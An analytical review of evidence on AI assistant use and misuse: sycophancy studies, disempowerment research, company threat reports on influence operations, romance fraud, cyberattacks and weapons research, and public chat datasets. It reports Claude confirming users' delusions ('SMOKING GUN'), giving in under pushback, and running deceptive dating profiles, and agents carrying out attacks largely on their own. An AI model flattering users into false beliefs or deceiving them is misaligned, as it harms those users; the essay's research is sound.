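In most of the belief clusters, the conversations escalated as they went on. Typically, a user mentioned a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user treated the confirmation as evidence for a larger suspicion. In one severe cluster, users took coincidences and technical glitches as proof of surveillance, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". (These words come from model-written summaries, which illustrate the conversations but don't reproduce them.) In another, Claude accepted users' claims to be prophets or divine beings.

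People who know that chatbots flatter them may still be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who suspects flattery and tries to estimate how much there is while learning from the chatbot's answers. The user soon notices excessive flattery and stops trusting the chatbot. If the flattery is less obvious, the user still gives the chatbot's agreement some weight, which can lead to a false belief. This is a mathematical result about an idealised user, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also found a great deal of flattery in real transcripts of delusional episodes.

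The finding that Claude rarely invented facts is less secure than the finding that it agreed too much. The first step discarded ordinary factual questions, and the grading instructions excluded faulty code and wrong calculations. A made-up dosage in a short, confident answer might never have reached Opus, and Opus might have missed the error if it had. The ranking of mechanisms also relies on cluster sizes, which Anthropic later advised outside researchers not to use for measuring prevalence. The study is good evidence that agreement can lead people into false beliefs, especially about their own lives, but it doesn't show that invented facts are a minor problem in everyday use.

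### Verdicts and scripts on request

Users who delegated value judgements to Claude mostly asked it to judge another person. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side, and sometimes told users to leave. When users delegated actions, they mostly wanted messages they could send. In one severe cluster, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. These users came back for the next message and apparently didn't learn to write their own.

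Users asked for nearly all of this. Anthropic emphasises that they gave up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude going along with it, and were not passively manipulated. People also usually keep control when they use a chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the human as leading in 72% of about 245,000 conversations.

People who use chatbots every day may not feel disempowered. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore consistently linked sustained use to a greater sense of agency. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini. The result doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues, since a person can feel more capable while believing something false. But it suggests that many people who delegate a decision feel they are getting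 more done and would object to calling this a loss.

Other users' accounts are closer to the original warning. One participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see dependence on AI, reported needing to talk to a chatbot before making a decision.

Some examples in *Who's in Charge?* are hard to see as disempowerment. In one cluster of about 50 cases with moderate potential for distorted actions, people gave detailed style instructions and asked for complete news articles that would get past AI detectors. The articles may be bad for readers, but the users seem to have got what they wanted.

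The artificial conversations that the researchers wrote for a later test raise a similar doubt. In one, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that told the user to stop and eat counted as disempowering. Another reply gave much the same advice but added that the user knew best, and it didn't count as disempowering. Many people would prefer the first reply and not be harmed by it.

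### The rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled about 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025, and about 6,500 from November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

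The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took place over several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement across a range of models. If the models were not becoming more sycophantic, the increase is more likely to have come from changes in the users or in what they chose to rate.

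The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential could rise even if ordinary use had not changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 30 of them with disempowerment potential and 300 about code that didn't work. If a better model eliminates 200 of the complaints about code, the same 30 conversations go from 3% of the sample to 3.75%. Software's share of the rated conversations did shrink.

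That can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within high-risk topics such as mental health and personal relationships. But the people giving feedback on those topics may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability increased more than any other amplifying factor, which could mean that more vulnerable people were leaving ratings or that users had become more willing to talk about their troubles.

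The rated conversations are clearly unlike ordinary traffic. The share showing signs of actual belief distortion rose to about 1% in August 2025, around twenty times the rate in the December sample, then partly fell by the end of the period. The data are therefore a reason to keep measuring, but weak evidence that Claude's users in general were losing more of their autonomy.

### Users liked these conversations

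Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of rated conversations. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was also higher when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users regretted an action or a value judgement.

These ratings fit the idea that people enjoy agreement and clear instructions, and change their minds only if they notice a bad result. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't notice, so they have no reason to change their rating. But Opus looked for regret, among other signs, when it identified distorted actions, so low ratings are expected in that group.

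Timing may exaggerate the difference. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential also became more common. Risky conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, which could raise their thumbs-up rate by up to about four percentage points. The researchers found the same pattern within each topic, but they don't report a comparison within each month. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

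The finding matters because developers train assistants partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best one. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training an assistant with this preference model would therefore probably neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

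An AI's agreement can also affect what people do after the conversation. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which a fully affirming AI made people less willing to repair a relationship and more trusting of the AI.

### Flattery in personal advice

Some later work uses the framework without measuring the rates again. For example, *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) matches it to the aims of a course that teaches people to resist flattery and false authority from AI.

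Anthropic followed up on sycophancy in its spring 2026 study of personal guidance. It used a classifier to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and kept its praise in proportion. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that an absent partner was in the wrong and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user hoped for it.

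Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships. The earlier study's screening instructions listed pushback as a sign of healthy use, but the higher rate of sycophancy suggests that it isn't always. Although users are thinking critically when they challenge a doubtful claim, those who argue until Claude gives in may get the kind of false confirmation the study was designed to detect.

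Anthropic then used these patterns to create training conversations about relationships for Claude Opus 4.7. It tested the model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user, as if the earlier replies were its own. In relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic can't determine how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 flatters people who ask for advice in ordinary use.

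## Enforcement records and threat reports on misuse

People who use an AI assistant to commit crimes have good reason to hide it, so a random sample of conversations reveals little about them. Most public evidence of misuse comes from accounts that AI companies have caught and banned. These records can show that a type of misuse happens and what the assistant contributed to it, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many offenders the companies missed.

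### How companies find misuse

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information. They review the activity, identify who is behind it where they can, and ban the accounts. Some cases later appear in public reports.

The cases published in threat reports are unusual ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones and warns that they aren't typical misuse, so readers can't tell from such a report who usually misuses AI or how serious the misuse usually is.

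Trends in the number of bans are also hard to interpret, because bans can rise while misuse falls. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse an assistant in one year and the company bans 100 of them. The next year, 800 accounts misuse it, but the company bans 200 of them because its detection has improved.

AI companies may see a propagandist plan a campaign before anything appears online, but they usually can't follow the material once it leaves the chat. Social media sites, banks and the police see the later stages of an operation. Evidence on whether the misuse worked is therefore often poor, and sometimes consists of the offenders' own claims.

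### Coordinated abuse and the errors of automatic flags

Some abuse becomes visible only when an analyst compares many accounts. When Anthropic uses Clio, its clustering tool, for safety investigations, a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe three networks that the company found and removed this way in 2024. One produced search-engine spam, with many accounts asking for keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. The third resold access to Claude.

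No single conversation revealed the coordination. Explicit role-play breaks Anthropic's rules even without coordination, but the company doesn't normally remove an account for one violation. None of the three networks fits the main types of misuse that researchers had predicted, which were fraud, influence campaigns, cyberattacks and weapons.

Tamkin and colleagues also compared two automatic ways of flagging conversations. Anthropic's existing safety classifiers flagged some conversations as violations, and a Claude model separately scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed. The two measures, averaged within each cluster, had a correlation of 0.71, so either one accounts for about half of the variation in the other across clusters.

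This moderate agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may appear, because the researchers treated the model's score as the truth even though people had not labelled all these conversations. Averaging over clusters also hides disagreements about single conversations.

The disagreements helped reveal mistakes. Besides the CVs and fantasy monsters already mentioned, the classifiers wrongly flagged questions about choosing a profile picture and about security-related programming. The CVs were probably flagged because their many personal details made them look like attempts to track someone.

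They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Some conversations in that cluster may not have broken the rules, and Claude may have refused some of the requests. But a count of flags would clearly have been a bad estimate of misuse, since it could be too high or too low. For this reason, Anthropic has staff review suspicious clusters before it removes anyone.

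### Elections

In the months before the November 2024 US general election, Anthropic watched for people using Claude to mass-produce misleading content, target particular groups of voters or impersonate candidates and election officials. Staff reviewed Clio's clusters of conversations about US politics and voting. Many conversations were harmless, such as requests to explain how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

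Writing a leaflet for a candidate is an ordinary part of politics, but it broke the rules because Anthropic bans the use of Claude for political campaigning. The 2024 record therefore gives little support to the fear of mass disinformation, at least on Claude. It doesn't rule out mass disinformation either, since Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many accounts Anthropic removed or what the rest were used for, and a propagandist could have used another model.

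Later cases are closer to what people feared. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce Russian-language articles and also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Several outlets then repeated the stories, so each seemed to confirm the others. Ahead of Kenya's 2027 election, a pro-government operator prepared posts that would appear to come from ordinary citizens.

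The most elaborate case was a commercial platform aimed at Malaysia. Its operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies from census data and millions of voter records. The system also ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site. This is the kind of campaign, aimed at particular groups, that Anthropic had looked for in 2024.

Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian material had spread into genuine communities. The operators' own dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but outsiders could not verify those figures, and the fake accounts were there to inflate them. In the Moldovan case, the one published post that matched Claude's text exactly had about 2,000 views, although a Russian news agency also ran similar headlines. None of this evidence shows whether anyone voted differently.

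### Influence campaigns

Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations, some of them connected with elections. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to Category Six. The ratings of five show how much material an operation can produce without finding an audience:

| Operation | What it produced | Category |
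|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency working for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Commercial election platform in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site and false dossiers | Two |
| Single operator supporting a party in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Three accounts linked to Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in several languages | Three |
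| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station, plus Telegram posts | Four |

The radio operation had the widest reach because it already had a station to broadcast from. Across all the cases, Anthropic found that genuine reach was widest when state media distributed the material.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has seven case studies, four of them covert influence operations. In one, the operators posted comments that ChatGPT had written in a single batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI.

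The assistants mostly did work that would once have needed an office full of people. They translated articles, invented journalists and rewrote real news with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. In the Central African Republic, the operator also had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommend which staff to dismiss.

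These cases are strong evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but weak evidence that it makes propaganda more influential. The operations reached few people, perhaps partly because Anthropic stopped several of them before they could build an audience. Operators careless enough to get caught may also have been worse at reaching people than those who weren't caught.

### Fraud

Scammers now use assistants to mass-produce messages and to keep up conversations with victims, both of which Weidinger and colleagues anticipated in 2022.

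The clearest misuse case Anthropic reported involved a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told users they would be talking to real people, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these Claude-run profiles sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep talking. The studio hired real people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

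The case also shows why fraud is hard to find in conversation records. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play or companionship and showed neither the deception nor the payments. A classifier applied to one conversation at a time might well have labeled these exchanges as emotional support.

In other scams, people talk to the victims and the assistant helps with office work. OpenAI banned a network, very probably in Cambodia, that lured Indonesian men to fake dating platforms and then charged them for invented "tasks". The network used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produce daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. It also used an AI chatbot to play a flirtatious receptionist. In isolated cases, users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer"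 when they asked for tax advice.

A second network posed as law firms that could recover money lost to other scammers. Its members used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar uses, including scripts and impersonation, by networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

The amount of money lost is much less certain. OpenAI inferred from the Cambodian scammers' ChatGPT prompts that they might be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. It couldn't verify this, and scammers may exaggerate their earnings to impress a supervisor. Romance scams are also much older than chatbots, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason this one attracted victims. These records confirm the prediction that criminals would use assistants for fraud, but they can't show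 how much extra fraud has resulted.

### Cyberattacks

The most detailed figures on misuse concern hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it omits others that Anthropic banned for the same reason that year.

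Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) sought help developing malware, another risk that Weidinger and colleagues had anticipated but not yet observed in 2022. Far fewer used it for the later stages of a break-in, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, help developing malware and other tools became less common, while some activities inside a victim's network became more common.

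The increase may well be real, but the researchers accept that better detection could explain part of it. The score also depends on judgement, because Claude grades users' technical skill and the score counts potential as well as actual damage. Guru and colleagues add that more people are using AI for attacks, but a rising share of high scores among banned accounts doesn't show that. The share could also rise if Anthropic became better at catching serious attackers and paid less attention to amateurs.

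In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out much of the attack by itself, while people set the direction and controlled the final theft of data. By September 2026, the company had seen criminals, lone activists and suspected state groups use similar methods. One person working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work in an attack that stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

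The attackers used familiar methods, such as phishing, logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting outdated devices. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit. Anthropic says AI has reduced the labour an attack requires, so victims who were once not worth the effort now are. This explanation is plausible, but the company has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, and its estimates of how much Claude helped are its investigators' judgements.

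Google also has evidence from the victims' side, because its security business Mandiant investigates break-ins. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying new kinds of malware that used AI in live operations. The February 2026 edition described more routine gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The May 2026 edition described "industrial-scale application" of AI.

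In May 2026, Google also announced that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it first. In September, Google reported that attackers were moving from simple prompting to more autonomous use of AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

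Anthropic and Google both sell AI and security products, and both may gain from publicity about threats they have stopped. But they also have reason to avoid making their own models look dangerous. They report the same direction of change, though they draw on partly different evidence.

### Weapons

Anthropic's 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. In each case, working scientists were doing research involving dangerous viruses or toxins. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries. Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines and painkillers.

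Claude's contribution varied. In a case involving bird flu, safeguards had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude had mostly done clerical work on data analysis and study design. In another, a newer model took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It considers the cases evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models for sensitive work, but not evidence of an imminent attack.

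The evidence on conventional weapons is more concrete. Anthropic describes three cases from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

The absence of a known mass-casualty attack is weak evidence about the risk. If such an attack would happen once in 30 years on average without AI, and AI has doubled that rate, the chance of three years without an attack has fallen only from about 90% to about 82%.

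Usage records can't settle the matter either. One group planning an attack among a billion users wouldn't show up in any statistic, and a competent group would avoid stating its purpose. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A classifier reading those researchers' questions would have had little chance of detecting a purpose they didn't know.

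The safeguards are also incomplete. Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. Two of the five cases involved new toxins and related molecules, and the work went ahead largely unimpeded. A low number of blocked requests would therefore show only that few people had made the kinds of requests the classifier was designed to detect.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026

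A much stronger warning came from outside the AI companies on 3 November 2026, when the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Software companies were already finding and fixing far more flaws, which officials took as a sign of what AI could do. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting such flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

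Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally built such software to test an organisation's own defences. One of these tools was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

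The two British statements can both be true. Attackers who used to work by hand could switch to AI agents, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total. The evidence may also have changed during those three weeks. Martin's account of the second statement contains no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the rise was or how much of it was additional crime.

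The rise could also look larger than it is because these tools are easy to recognise. The NCSC describes them as noisy, meaning they leave obvious traces. An attacker who asks a chatbot for advice leaves no such traces for the victim to find, so earlier AI-assisted attacks may have been counted as ordinary ones. Even so, a national agency that hears from victims reports the same direction of change as the AI companies, without depending on their detection systems.

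The NCSC's account supports a modest version of the original prediction. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, and they didn't get tired, but they gave typical attackers no new capability and exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### Misuse outside the companies' records

The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because attackers can use open models and illegal resellers, the enforcement records described above omit much of the activity.

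The developer of an open-weight model doesn't receive users' requests and has no accounts to ban. When access is resold, the developer receives the requests but can't easily tell who sent them. One reseller that Anthropic found was passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, an attacker used a stolen key to a company's Claude account for about three weeks, so the requests appeared to come from a legitimate business. Anthropic also found a reseller that advertised Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model.

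Offenders also spread their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes this practice. The dating-app studio did the same, using Claude for the conversations and another model for the pictures. Sharing information between companies helps only if every model involved belongs to a company that keeps records.

A ban may therefore end an offender's use of one assistant without ending the operation. OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement after its user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI learned of the wider effort only through these reports, which described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models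 running on the organisation's own machines.

Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban stopped the consultant from doing further development work with Claude but did not stop the surveillance.

Better safeguards could make enforcement records more misleading. If safeguards drive offenders to open-weight models, companies will ban fewer accounts while the number of victims stays the same or grows. Investigators could check for this by starting from the victims. Among attacks that show signs of AI assistance, they could work out what share involved a model whose provider had kept logs, and how many of those the provider had already noticed. This would give a rough estimate of how much AI-assisted crime the enforcement records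 miss.

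## Public and donated conversations as an independent check

Companies produced most of the usage evidence described so far, and outsiders can't check it against the underlying conversations. Anyone can read several million other conversations, which people agreed to publish, shared by link or donated to a study. Researchers can use these to repeat a company's method and see what it leaves out. But the people in these collections aren't typical users either, and who is missing depends on how each collection came about.

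### Who is in the open collections

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models, sometimes two at once with the models' names hidden. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations that identified someone, but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them. The average conversation had only two exchanges. People go to a site like this to see what a model can do, and probably few go there to discuss personal problems such as a divorce.

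*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their transcripts collected anonymously. OpenAI charged for GPT-4 at the time, so the offer must have attracted people who wanted to use it for free. It may also have attracted people who didn't want certain requests linked to their own accounts. Of the collections the researchers compared, WildChat had the richest variety of potentially toxic uses.

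Both projects asked for consent before the conversation started, so users knew that strangers might read what they typed. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by collecting conversations afterwards. The researchers searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for links people had created to share their chats on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. These users weren't writing for researchers, but they chose which conversations to share, and presumably favored answers that were useful, impressive or funny and left out the embarrassing ones.

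A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, extends ShareChat to nine platforms and adds conversations every week. Its creators point out that older collections lag live traffic by 6 to 12 months and often leave out harmful output. *Sharetrawl* overrepresents Grok relative to ChatGPT, with more than 80,000 conversations from Grok and 114,198 from ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has many times as many users.

| Collection | Conversations | Dates |
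|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000, from 210,479 users | April to August 2023 |
| WildChat, first release | About 1 million | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| WildChat, larger release | About 3.2 million, after a filter for toxic content | April 2023 to July 2025 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| sharetrawl | 244,484, about a third of them from ShareChat's list of links | Updated to September 2026 |

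### How far the collections differ

When Tamkin and colleagues compared WildChat with Claude's traffic, they noticed that WildChat contains many image-generation prompts. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that over 200,000 transcripts in the larger WildChat release, about 6% of the total, begin with the same instruction to act as an AI named Zexy in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. Someone had apparently connected the free service to the game. Its researchers also identified a group of prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They removed both groups from most of their analysis, but noted that a company developing a chatbot would want to know about such uses.

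Repeated prompts are common. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, started with 766,545 English conversations from LMSYS and had 415,087 left after removing duplicates, standard templates and texts that also appeared in other collections. A percentage calculated from the raw data could therefore depend heavily on a few prompts that people copied repeatedly.

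An early count of WildChat's topics suggests that its users were far from typical of ChatGPT users. According to Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, two Washington Post journalists sorted a random sample of 458 queries and classed 21% as creative writing and role-play, 18% as homework help, 15% as work or business and 7% as coding. On ChatGPT itself, 47% of messages were about work in June 2024, just after the first WildChat release ends. The sample's margin of error is about three or four percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The definitions differ, since some of the coding and writing in WildChat was probably for work, but the work and coding queries together come to only 22%. This supports Anthropic's view that public collections skew towards casual use.

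Suh and Chang applied the same categories to three collections, which makes the comparison fairer. One is ShareGPT, an early collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The table gives the proportion of English conversations that contain each category, and one conversation can contain several.

| Category | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 45% | 47% | 66% |
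| Arts and entertainment | 62% | 36% | 43% |
| Health and relationships | 37% | 35% | 36% |
| Advice, guidance and recommendations | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Role-play or social simulation | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Adult and illicit content | 5% | 10% | 2% |

Adult and illicit content is about six times as common in conversations from the site for testing models as in conversations that people chose to share. Someone could therefore make such use seem widespread or rare by choosing which collection to cite.

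Health and relationships are the exception, at slightly over a third of conversations in all three collections. In Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance, by contrast, people asking what to do about their health or relationships made up only about 2% of Claude conversations (39% of the 6% that sought guidance). Most of the gap must come from the definitions, since a label that fits a third of all conversations presumably includes short stories about couples and biology homework as well as requests for help.

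Matching the topics of two collections, for example by reweighting one, doesn't correct for these differences enough to make one group of users a stand-in for the other. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to guess which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It chose correctly between WildChat and LMSYS 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then selected subsets of the two that matched in topic, in what users wanted, in how they followed up and in average length. The classifier was still right 75% of the time, so people in the two collections evidently write differently even when they ask about the same things.

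### The AI Observatory's test of a company filter

The AI Observatory is a public platform that tries to check AI companies' usage data against open conversations. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it is led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate. Reuel says of the companies' data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The project combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing collections, involving about 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

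A model labelled the conversations with a list of 145 features covering what users wanted, how they interacted, the topic, the form of the answer and any sensitive use. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that the project has released these labels but not the conversations. Other researchers can therefore apply one set of definitions to several companies' models, which no company report allows.

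In its central test, the team reproduced the filter that Anthropic had used to select work conversations for its Economic Index and applied it to the Observatory's conversations. The filter removed 48% of them. The removed conversations contained much more sensitive material:

| Share of conversations with | Removed by the filter | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health or relationship topics | 44.2% | 31.2% |
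| Harassment or hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The last column probably shows rates for the Observatory conversations that pass Anthropic's filter. MINT Research describes these as the rates "in Anthropic's analysis", which could also mean Claude's real traffic, but that is much less likely because the Observatory's researchers can't label Claude's traffic. The numbers are also consistent with the first reading. If 48% of conversations have a rate of 44.2% and the other 52% have a rate of 31.2%, the overall rate for health and relationships is about 37%. Suh and Chang found between 35% and 37% when they used the Observatory's categories on three of its seven sources.

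On that reading, the filter removes about 57% of the conversations on health or relationships, 82% of those with harassment or hate, and 87% of those with sexual content. A filter that ignored topic would remove 48% of each. Someone who used the filtered data to judge how people misuse assistants would therefore miss most of the evidence.

Anthropic's publications don't fit very well with the suspicion that the company reports only the respectable part of its traffic and hides the rest. When the Economic Index first appeared in February 2025, Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, described its filter openly in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025): "we filter that sample down to only conversations that are actually about work". A study of which jobs use AI needs such a filter. The January 2026 edition of the index covered personal use, and Anthropic has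 also published separate studies of emotional support and distorted beliefs, neither of which made the company look especially good.

Independent researchers filter their data in much the same way. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which uses WildChat to look for failures that users don't notice, excluded every conversation tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing its sample of 100,000. The sample therefore doesn't represent all WildChat use, a limitation it shares with the Economic Index.

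The better criticism is that the company alone decides which questions to study with its data. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond. If no team at a company studies how often people use its assistant to harass someone, nobody outside can find out, even if the company filters nothing from its reports.

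The Observatory can't answer that question either. The 27.5% harassment rate among the removed conversations probably reflects the sources more than ordinary users, since LMSYS kept its unsafe conversations and attracted people who test what models will do. Guo also warns that donated conversations may underrepresent sensitive matters, because people may be reluctant to share them. The test is good evidence of what a work filter removes, but poor evidence of how much harassment or sexual content occurs in conversations with Claude.

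### Differences between models and over time

The Observatory's researchers also found that people used Anthropic's models more for coding, Gemini more for social interaction and role-play, and ChatGPT more for homework. People used Grok more for news and politics, and misinformation was concentrated in those conversations.

The coding result agrees with the companies' own data. The other results are harder to interpret because conversations with different models often come from different collections. One of the seven sources consists entirely of shared Grok chats, while many of the ChatGPT conversations come from WildChat's free service. People may well share a chatbot's political answers to win arguments online, so shared Grok chats could contain a lot of politics even if most Grok users never mentioned it. A fair test would compare the models within one collection, such as ShareChat, where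 users of all five platforms chose to share their chats.

WildChat conversations grew longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk, and the assistant reminded people less often that it was a chatbot. The researchers interpret this as growing use for companionship, which would fit the prediction of emotional dependence. But the 200,000 transcripts from the Blockman Go group chat are an obvious alternative explanation, because teenagers chatting with Zexy between games would produce plenty of small talk without anyone becoming attached to an assistant. The companionship interpretation would be more convincing if the trend persisted without these transcripts.

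Sensitive exchanges became less frequent over the same period, perhaps because of stronger safeguards. A change in filtering could also make them seem less frequent. The larger WildChat release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so combining it with older, unfiltered conversations would show a decline in sensitive use even if users' behavior had not changed.

### Private information in open logs

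Open collections are well suited to testing the prediction that people would tell assistants private things, because the disclosure happens in the conversation itself. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) labelled 5,000 WildChat conversations by task and sensitive topic. Over 70% of queries contained personally identifiable information, such as a name, although WildChat's publishers had already tried to remove it. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic that isn't identifying in itself, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

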